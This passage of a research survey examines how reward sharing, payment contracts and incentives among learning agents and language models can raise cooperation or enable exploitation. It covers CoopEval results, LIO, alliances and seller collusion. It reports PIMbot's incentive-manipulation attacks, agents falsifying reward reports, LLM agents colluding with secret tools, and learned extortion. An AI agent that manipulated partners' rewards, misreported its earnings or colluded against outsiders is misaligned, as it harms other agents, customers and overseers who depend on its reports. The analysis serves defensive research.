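| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no reasoning | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Gemini, reasoning | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
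| Claude | 0.89 | −0.31 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The average score over all players can't exceed 1, so if one model scores above 1, at least one other player must score below 1. The higher-scoring model may have defected against a cooperator or received payments under the contract.

Claude's low average comes from Public Goods, where it got 0.85 points per game, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed. The group averaged 1.44 points, which means that players contributed about 88 per cent of the time. A player that always contributed alongside such partners would get about 1.38 points, so defection by the other players can't explain Claude's score.

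The variation between repetitions suggests that payments were responsible instead. Claude's average has a standard error of 0.62 over the three repetitions, whereas the group's has one of 0.003. If two repetitions were alike and one was different, these figures imply that Claude got about 1.47 in each of the two similar repetitions and −0.40 in the other. Without payments, no player can get less than 0.5 in this game. By the same calculation, Qwen and the two versions of Gemini each did better than usual in one repetition, and their gains total 1.84 points per game, close to Claude's drop of 1.87. The most likely explanation is that Claude made one or more very large payments to these models in a single repetition.

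Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. But under a contract that rewards contributing, a player who contributes receives money when others withhold. To lose money, Claude must have contributed under a contract that rewarded withholding, or withheld under one that penalised it. The second could happen by chance, because a model with even a small probability of withholding will occasionally pay the penalty.

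Without that one repetition, Claude would average about 0.87 overall and Gemini without reasoning about 1.06, so most of the gap between 0.56 and 1.14 seems to come from a few games. Gemini still scored above 1 in the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game, but the averages don't show how much of this came from payments and how much from defection.

The weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, scored higher on average with contracts than without them in all four dilemmas. Across all models and dilemmas, 23 of the 24 average scores rose, and the exception was Claude's in Public Goods. Stronger models took more of the gains, but these averages show little exploitation in the strict sense of leaving weaker models worse off. There could still have been losses in individual games.

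### What happens when successful models spread

People may copy or deploy the agents that earn most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. Each model $m$ starts with an equal share $x_m$ of the population. At every step, its share changes according to its average reward $u_m(x)$ against the current population:

$$x_m \leftarrow \frac{x_m\,e^{0.1\,u_m(x)}}{\sum_k x_k\,e^{0.1\,u_k(x)}}$$

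Small differences add up over the 1,000 steps. If one model consistently earned 0.1 more than another, it would end up about 22,000 times as common relative to its starting share.

Without any arrangement, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. With contracts, the average score rose from 0.80 to 1.00. Mediation ended at 1.00 and repetition at 0.99, so the simulation isn't evidence that contracts work better than either.

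The rise shows that, with contracts, the more cooperative of these six models tended to outcompete the others. The rise also removed most opportunities to profit from weaker partners. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 in the original population but 1.00 in the final one. In one Public Goods simulation, Qwen began with the second-highest reward and finished with the second-lowest.

However, the models never learn or change their behaviour in this simulation. Only their shares of the population change, based on rewards from games they have already played. The simulation can't show whether a model trained to earn as much as possible would find a contract that exploits the others, or whether a new model with such a strategy could spread. With only three repetitions per combination, a few unusual games can also affect which models survive.

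The games are much simpler than Harvest or Clean Up. Players act only once after signing, everyone knows the payoffs, and the program always collects the payments. A contract can name the actions it rewards, so nobody has to work out from thousands of steps whether an agent cooperated. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that cooperation in such simplified settings isn't enough reason to expect it in real situations. Newer models have also replaced the six tested in the benchmark, and the results may not apply to them.

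### Negotiating payments for work

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets language models bargain over payments in less restricted settings, including a simulated software company. The models' instructions cover two stages. Before acting, each model judges whether its plan would help or harm the others, then offers or asks for compensation. After the task, the models estimate how much each contributed and negotiate how to divide the reward.

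The estimate uses the Shapley value, the average amount an agent adds to a group over all orders in which agents could join. In the two-agent version of Escape Room described earlier, neither agent can achieve anything alone, and together they earn 10 − 1 = 9. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds 9, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent at the door should pay the other 5.5.

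The paper's formula for the second stage doesn't give this result because it uses only what the full group would lose without an agent and leaves out the smaller groups. Each agent could then claim 9, so the claims would total 18 when only 9 is available. The models would have to negotiate to settle the difference.

In the experiments, the models did not agree on how to divide the reward in Escape Room through ordinary negotiation, but the full procedure led them to cooperate. It also improved cooperation in a multi-step battle game and the software simulation. But without enforcement or the prospect of working together again, a selfish agent would keep the whole reward of 10 once the door is open.

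### Training language models with shared rewards or payments

*Avalon-M1* (2026) trains all its language-model agents on one collective reward, without separate credit for each agent's contribution. This is equivalent to full reward exchange, with $s = 1/n$. The agents learn their own roles and hierarchy instead of following fixed ones. Because the designer gives them all the same goal, the method doesn't test whether agents with separate interests would agree to share rewards.

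A high team reward may not show that agents are working together. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) cites evidence that trained agents can score well in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked while depending very little on one another.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing the group's reward by Shapley value during training. An agent that contributed nothing would receive nothing, and one that made the result worse would receive a negative reward. This would address the problem of lazy agents when each agent receives the full team reward, but it would require estimating what every smaller group could have achieved.

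*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to training agents with separate interests. It trains models in two-player social dilemmas with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that takes the other agent's learning into account. The researchers then froze the trained agent and trained an ordinary learner against it, but the learner could not exploit it. This is a harder test than CoopEval's because the opponent could adapt, but the agents had no contracts or payments.

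*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) trains a model to bargain over the price of an item, first by imitating example negotiations and then by reinforcement learning. The opponent, GPT-4.1, stays fixed, partly because two models that learn together can settle into poor equilibria. The payments are for goods, so the experiment doesn't test whether payments can stop agents from harming each other.

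None of these experiments trains language models to propose and sign payment contracts in a social dilemma while their partners also learn. CoopEval's models could write workable contracts from a prompt, but training might teach them to cooperate more reliably or to write terms that mislead weaker partners.

Huang (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argues that no realistic set of rules can remove all the welfare lost to selfishness, and that agents should also give weight to others' welfare. In experiments with language models, such prosocial agents improved outcomes in resource-allocation games and standard social dilemmas. Tewolde objects that, in an open system, one can't assume that every owner will deploy a prosocial agent, or that these agents will stay prosocial under pressure to earn more. GPT-4o illustrates this objection in the simulation without contracts, where it cooperated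 more than the other models, earned less and disappeared.

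## When sharing turns into exploitation

Most experiments on reward sharing measure success by welfare, the group's total reward. This total can rise even when one agent loses, and it leaves out anyone outside the group. Exploitation, in the strict sense used so far, means that a sharing scheme lets one party gain by making another worse off than it would be without the scheme. High welfare can hide exploitation, as well as unequal outcomes that leave nobody worse off.

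| What a high total can hide | Test | Is it exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent loses by taking part | Compare its return with what it earns when nobody uses the scheme | Yes, if another party gains from the loss |
| One side gets almost all the gains | Divide each agent's gain by the group's total gain | No, this is a question of fairness |
| A recipient lives on others' work | Train the group without that agent and see whether the others earn more | Only if the others earn less than they would without the scheme |
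| An agent falsifies rewards or reports | Compare the reports with the rewards the environment paid | Only if the victim earns less than it would without the scheme; otherwise it is cheating over how to divide the gains |
| Members gain at outsiders' expense | Compare the outsiders' returns with and without the scheme | Yes, even if every member agreed to it |

A proposer that keeps the whole surplus from a contract is therefore not exploiting its partners, who get what they would have had without the contract. An unfair division may still undermine cooperation. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) argues that cooperation lasts only if participants share its costs and benefits fairly.

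Whether an idle recipient is exploiting its partner depends on what the partner would have earned without sharing. Suppose A earns 10, B does nothing, and they split the reward equally. If A would have earned 8 without the scheme, it loses 3 and B is exploiting it. But if A would have earned only 4, because B used to strip the orchard, A gains 1 and B is not exploiting it.

The strict test protects whatever an agent could get before the scheme, including gains from harming others. In the earlier example, A gains 4 from an act that reduces B's reward by 10. If someone imposes reward exchange on them, A abstains and gets 0, so by the test B has exploited A. Most people would say the exchange had only stopped A from harming B. The test is more convincing when the agent that loses reward was not harming anyone beforehand.

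### A cooperator that goes unpaid

Chelărescu's (2021) master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how exploitation arises among LIO agents, which learn to reward one another. One agent rewards another for a helpful action until the action becomes a habit. Because giving rewards is penalised, the first agent then learns to give less for as long as the other's behaviour stays the same. The recipient may end up performing the action without any reward.

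Chelărescu measures the harm to agent $i$ as

$$e_i = \max\big(0,\; G_i^{\text{independent}} - G_i^{\text{incentives}}\big)$$

The first term is the agent's return when all agents learn independently. The second is its return when they can reward one another, including any gifts it receives. A positive value means the agent would have done better in a group without incentives.

For the main test, Chelărescu used the two-agent Escape Room but lowered the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1. With a reward of 10, independent learners both go to the closed door and lose 1 each. An agent that goes to the lever and receives no shared reward also loses 1, so the measure would show no exploitation against that baseline, even though the agent could have had 0 by staying where it was. With a reward of 1.1, independent learners stay where they are, so the baseline is 0.

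The table shows the returns after training. The LIO figures for Escape Room follow from the rules of the game, given that one agent takes the whole reward at the door and the other pulls the lever without receiving a share.

| Game and method | One agent | The other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, independent learners | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape Room, LIO | 1.1 (door) | −1 (lever) | 0.1 |
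| Escape Room, LIO with refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean Up, independent learners | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Clean Up, LIO | 100 (cleaner) | −60 (picker) | 40 |

In Escape Room, LIO raised welfare by 0.1 while making the agent at the lever worse off by 1. Chelărescu suggests that such an agent is stuck at a local optimum, which is plausible given how these agents learn. If a simple policy-gradient learner pulls the lever with probability $p$ and otherwise stays put, its expected update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so an agent that almost always pulls the lever gets updates about 25 times smaller than one that pulls it half the time.

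Chelărescu's remedy gives each agent an extra action that discards all the gifts it would have received. A rejected gift still reduces the sender's reward, which should teach the sender to make a fair offer, one that at least covers what the recipient gives up by cooperating. Adding this action ended both the exploitation and the cooperation. Both agents stayed at the start and earned 0.

The game left very little room for a fair gift, because the agent at the lever needs at least 1 and the agent at the door loses out if it gives more than 1.1. With the original reward of 10, any gift between 1 and 10 would leave both better off than staying put, so the remedy might do better there. A more basic weakness is that refusing gifts can protect the agent at the lever only before it forms the habit. Once it is working for nothing, it has no gifts left to refuse. Chelărescu proposes that recipients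 should instead learn to anticipate how accepting a gift will change their own future behaviour, much as LIO's givers already do.

In Clean Up, the picker gave rewards to the cleaner and ended up 65 below its independent return, because it gave far more than its apples were worth. When it tried to give less, the cleaner stopped cleaning. LIO's default settings probably contributed to this. They barely penalize the giver for gifts in Clean Up during training, so an agent can easily learn to give too much, whereas Chelărescu's returns evidently subtract the full amount given. Chelărescu acknowledges that refusing gifts would not have helped the picker.

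### Manipulated gifts and false reports

Yang and colleagues, who designed LIO, warned that agents might misuse incentives to exploit others. They suggested drawing solutions from research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines rewards. Their own experiment with one LIO agent and one ordinary learner shows why the danger is hard to measure. The gifts made up for what the ordinary learner lost by cooperating with a defector, so it was no worse off if the gifts are counted as reward. But if the gifts were only numbers in its training signal, its owner lost 1.

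In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) manipulated LIO in simulated robots. In one attack, a robot offered incentives to others but ignored those it received, and it consistently earned more than its partners. In Escape Room, the attack also helped the group learn faster, because one agent had settled on going to the door. Training took 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two agents, and 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the manipulator reached its highest reward at its partner's expense.

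In the other attack on incentives, a robot sent its partners a constant reward of 50, five times the reward at the door, whatever they did. Groups had some success during the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, and then stopped completing the task. Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the fake reward overwhelms all others, so the partners stop learning. But a constant reward doesn't change the average update, so the damage probably came from the noise it adds. If the fake reward arrives at every step, the partners also have a reason not to leave through the door, because leaving ends it.

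The attacker gains nothing from a task that nobody completes, so this is sabotage rather than exploitation. The attack worked only because LIO agents accepted any gift without checking it.

False reports of reward can shift gains without stopping cooperation. In the earlier example, agent A splits everything equally with B but reports only 6 of the 10 it earns. If B earns 8, the lie leaves B with 7 instead of 9. Whether A has exploited B in the strict sense depends on what B would have earned without the agreement. B still gains from the scheme if it would have earned 5, but is worse off if it would have earned 8.

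Mechanism design can reduce the incentive to lie. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) proves that a mechanism that learns about its environment is asymptotically truthful, meaning agents can't gain by misreporting their rewards in the long run. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) divides a joint reward by asking each agent to evaluate its peers and predict how others will evaluate them, rather than to report what it earned. In a large enough group, an agent that expects honesty from the others does best by being honest, and the shares add up to the available reward. The proof assumes that agents don't collude, so an agent could still give a peer some of its reward in exchange for a better evaluation.

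### Can agents abuse reward shares?

Kölle and colleagues write that share trading offers agents "no clear strategy" for exploiting one another. This holds in their Prisoner's Dilemma when each agent owns half of the other's reward, because both then receive the same amount in every outcome and neither can gain at the other's expense.

The claim is weaker when agents earn different amounts, because they still swap equal percentages. Suppose A would earn 10 without trading and B would earn 2. If they swap half their rewards and neither changes its behaviour, both get 6, so A loses 4 and B gains 4. A would want to reverse the trade, but B can refuse. B's right to refuse makes the stake last, but it also protects an agent that trades and then does nothing useful.

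A low earner can therefore gain simply by swapping with high earners and refusing to swap back. A well-informed A would reject the first trade, but an agent that learns by trial and error may accept it before discovering what it is worth. The version for Clean Up limits the damage, because agents choose new proportions before every episode and any of them can veto sharing. Kölle and colleagues tested only two or three agents and did not train any of them to abuse the market, so their experiments provide little evidence of how often such strategies would appear.

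### The agent that does all the cleaning

Like a lazy agent, the full-time cleaner in Willis and colleagues' experiments earned nothing directly, but the others' harvest depended on its work.

Willis and colleagues give the training results as group totals, which allow a rough estimate of whether a full-time cleaner gains from sharing. When agents keep a quarter of their reward, the cleaner would receive an eighth of the harvest, about 577 on average, and each of the other six agents would receive about 673. The cleaner gains if it would have earned less than 577 without sharing. Groups whose agents kept a third of their reward averaged 521 per agent, and the total generally rose as agents shared more. An average agent therefore probably earned less than 521 without sharing, so the cleaner probably gained.

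The recording that shows the cleaner comes from the end of training. By then the agents had probably reached a full team reward, under which the cleaner receives exactly as much as everyone else. Exploitation is even less likely in that case. Four figures would settle the matter:

- **The same agent's return before and after sharing.** A fall would show that it lost by taking part. The group average can't show this, because the agent may have been an unusually good picker.
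- **Its return if it alone stopped cleaning.** If this is higher, the cleaner is stuck in a habit, like Chelărescu's agent at the lever.
- **The other six agents' harvest without it.** This would show how much of the group's reward depends on the cleaner, which matters for fairness.
- **What cleaning costs its owner.** Cleaning has no direct cost in the game, but a real robot would use energy and wear out.

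When agents compete for a resource, the figure for how the group would do without the agent must be set carefully. In Commons Harvest, one agent harvesting alone did better than all seven together, so an agent contributes to the group by staying idle.

### Alliances against a third player

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) shows how contracts can harm an agent that has not signed them. In the game Gifting, each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end receives a payoff of 1, split equally if there is a tie.

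If everyone always discards, all three tie and get 1/3 each. No player gains by giving away a chip without getting one back, since this only helps a rival. But two players that exchange chips both beat the third and get 1/2 each. The exchange requires trust, because each has an incentive to receive a chip and then discard its own.

Independent learners soon stopped giving and settled on the three-way tie. They could not turn each other into reliable partners, but when a program that copied one learner's moves replaced another player, that learner discovered that its gifts would be returned and began to give.

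Hughes and colleagues then let agents sign contracts. At every step, each agent could propose a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two proposals matched, the program forced both agents to comply. In one experiment, only two of the three agents could make contracts.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only agents 1 and 2 can sign | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

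The two signatories each gained 1/6, and the third agent lost its entire 1/3. Both signatories agreed to every contract, but they exploited the outsider. Hughes and colleagues compare the exchange of chips to economic activity, which rises from zero with contracts. But the total payoff is always 1, so the contracts only moved reward from the outsider to the signatories.

When all three agents could sign contracts, they competed to join an alliance, and the agent without a partner got nothing. If each were left out equally often, all would still average 1/3 over many games, so the harm would be a matter of luck in each game rather than a lasting disadvantage. The disadvantage would last if two agents formed a permanent alliance or if one agent could not sign contracts.

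Alliances also formed when the program punished broken contracts instead of forcing agents to comply. An agent that didn't keep its promise within six steps received a penalty of 1. At first, agents learned that signing led to punishment, so the researchers made them offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents eventually learned to keep their promises, and again two got 1/2 each while the third got nothing.

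Such opportunities may be common. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two actions and a fixed total payoff. In 54 per cent of them, some fixed behaviour by one player put the other two in a social dilemma. The pair could gain at the third player's expense by resolving the dilemma.

Alliances can also affect who does the work. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two of the four language-model agents in a version of Clean Up can collude. They spare each other from a beam that freezes its target for five steps, and they can leave the cleaning to the other two. One could not tell from the total number of apples who had done the cleaning.

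### When sellers share their profits

The outsiders may also be customers. Suppose two sellers with no costs produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, and the market price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$. If each seller keeps a proportion $s$ of its profit and gives the other the rest, the equilibrium output of each is

$$q = \frac{12s}{1+2s}$$

The buyers' gain is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay.

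| Proportion kept, $s$ | Output of each seller | Price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 3/4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 34.6 | 25.9 | 60.5 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

Full sharing raises the two learning agents' combined profit by 4 but costs the buyers 14, for a net loss of 10. It still counts as a success by the usual measure, which includes only the learning agents' earnings. For them, sharing resolves a social dilemma in which each had an incentive to produce too much.

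Economists have studied the same incentives in markets where large investors own stakes in competing firms. *Characteristics Design* (2026) models this common ownership by having each firm put some weight on a rival's profit, just as reward exchange makes each seller weight the other's profit by $(1-s)/s$ relative to its own. It finds that the net effect on the market depends on how firms choose both their product designs and their output, so the harm in the example does not always occur.

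Learning agents can also raise prices without sharing anything. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, describe collusion as an outcome in which the colluding agents earn more, and a third party is worse off, than in competitive equilibrium. They point to the US government's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which alleged that its software helped landlords coordinate rent increases. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in two-station markets rose after both stations adopted pricing algorithms.

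The experimental evidence is mixed. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), sellers trained with deep reinforcement learning set prices above the competitive level even when they could not see their rivals' prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) found that it was difficult to reach an equilibrium in which all the agents earned more than under competition. The sellers did not share their profits in either study.

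Without sharing, sellers usually need the threat of retaliation to keep prices high. In the example, if both sellers produce 3, each earns 18. A seller that raises its output to 4.5 earns 20.25, so it needs a reason not to. Sivachandran and Paleja's method, CURB, tries to remove such threats by subtracting a penalty from a seller's reward during training:

$$r_j - \lambda\cdot\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi_j(a\mid\text{rival defected})-\pi_j(a\mid\text{rival cooperated})\big|$$

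The sum measures how much seller $j$'s actions differ depending on whether its rival has undercut it or kept prices high, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The method substantially reduced collusion among Q-learning agents, whether they chose prices or quantities.

CURB would not detect collusion through profit sharing. If the sellers split their profits equally, one that raises its output from 3 to 4.5 earns 16.9 instead of 18, so both keep output low without any threat, and the penalty is zero. A test based on the buyers' losses would still detect the harm. Competition law could have a similar gap. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) points out that a proposed ban on pricing algorithms that reward and punish rivals would not cover agents that never see a rival's price.

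Removing retaliation everywhere would also discourage some useful cooperation. A strategy that copies its partner's last move can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but CURB would give it the largest possible penalty. The penalty makes sense for sellers that harm their customers, but not for fishing boats that use the same threats to prevent overfishing.

### Limiting what agents can transfer

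A cap on gifts would have stopped the fake rewards of 50 in *PIMbot*. LIO's original design limits each gift to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Clean Up. Yang and colleagues chose these limits to make incentives large enough to work, but the limits also restrict what a manipulator can send. A cap below 1 in Escape Room would be too strict, because no single giver could offset the penalty for pulling the lever.

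Agents that share a fixed proportion of their reward can limit their exposure by sharing only as much as the dilemma requires. Willis and colleagues calculate this minimum. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma it is just over a quarter of an agent's reward, so the agent could lose less to a useless partner than if it gave away half. In a game where the minimum is 97 per cent, keeping to it offers almost no protection.

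A public goods game from the 2025 paper by Willis and colleagues can illustrate the drawback of a limit. Suppose four players each have 1 unit to keep or contribute. The first half-unit that a player contributes triples in value, the second doubles, and all four players split the result equally. A contribution that grows by a factor $k$ is worthwhile for an agent when $s < k/4$.

| Proportion kept, $s$ | Each player contributes | Welfare |
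|---|---|---|
| Above 3/4 | 0 | 4 |
| Between 1/2 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 8 |
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 10 |

A rule preventing agents from giving away more than 40 per cent of their reward would reduce welfare from 10 to 8. A 20 per cent limit would reduce it to 4.

Banning private payments altogether could also do harm. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which some cooperators give up some of their own payoff to reward or punish others. An authority might regard such rewards as bribery. But when the authority penalised the agents that gave rewards or punishments, both cooperation and welfare fell. Penalising defectors was the only form of punishment that consistently helped. Rewards add to welfare in this model only when the recipient gains more than the giver loses, so the result may not apply to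 plain transfers.

### Letting agents refuse

In theory, a veto over contracts guarantees that each signatory expects to do at least as well as it would without the contract. This protects only agents that can predict a contract's effects. In CoopEval, language models could refuse any contract, yet one of them averaged less in Public Goods than it would have received if nobody had contributed. In Chelărescu's experiment, the option to refuse gifts removed the risk of exploitation but also the benefit of cooperating. Welfare fell by only 0.1, but the loss could be much larger in a game with more to gain.

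A right to leave the sharing arrangement later might suit the agent at the lever better than a right to refuse it at the start. But a right to leave would make cooperation harder to sustain, because an agent could also leave just as its turn came to share reward.

A veto for members does not protect outsiders. If the third player in Gifting could block alliances, all three would get 1/3 again, with no loss of welfare. If the buyers in the market example could block profit sharing, welfare would be 64 instead of 54. But an outsider with a veto could also block a harmless agreement unless the members paid the outsider to allow it.

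### Dividing reward by contribution

The Shapley value, an agent's average contribution to the group, would give each agent in Chelărescu's Escape Room half of the total reward of 0.1. The agent at the door would give the other 1.05, and both would do better than if they stayed put. This would not reduce welfare, since it only moves reward between them. Experiments by Hua and colleagues suggest that a procedure based on the Shapley value can help language models cooperate.

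Payments are much harder to calculate in larger games. Seven agents can form 127 different groups, and a direct calculation would require training each group, which would take 635 training runs with five random seeds. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that contributions are difficult to measure directly and have their models estimate them instead, which lets agents exaggerate.

The calculation also assumes that each group of agents has a definite value. But in Harvest, how much three agents can collect depends on whether the other four leave the apples alone. Giving the three a value therefore requires an assumption about how the other four would behave, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline.

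### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that cooperate with the partners they trained with may be easy for others to take advantage of. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained an agent against a range of simple partners until it could quickly find the best response to each. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means behaving so that the other side's best response is to give in. In the classic form of extortion, the victim still gets at least as much as under mutual defection, so the result is an unfair division rather than exploitation in the strict sense. When two extorting agents trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation.

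A test with fixed partners would have missed this weakness. Designers should therefore test a sharing scheme against a new agent trained to earn as much as possible from its members, and record every member's return. None of the experiments described here included such a test of reward exchange or contracts. The main drawback of testing this way is the extra training, unless designers respond by making agents so cautious that they stop cooperating. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of cooperation by having an agent predict how its partner will respond to its actions. The agent is meant to encourage cooperation without becoming easy for free-riders to exploit, and it needs to observe only its own reward.

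Changing partners regularly could also break up alliances, but lower profits after a swap don't prove collusion. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* acknowledges that swapping partners can't show whether profits fell because an agent had adapted to its old partner or because meeting a stranger is ordinarily difficult. Regular changes can also reduce useful cooperation. In CoopEval, language models cooperated much more when they kept meeting the same partners.
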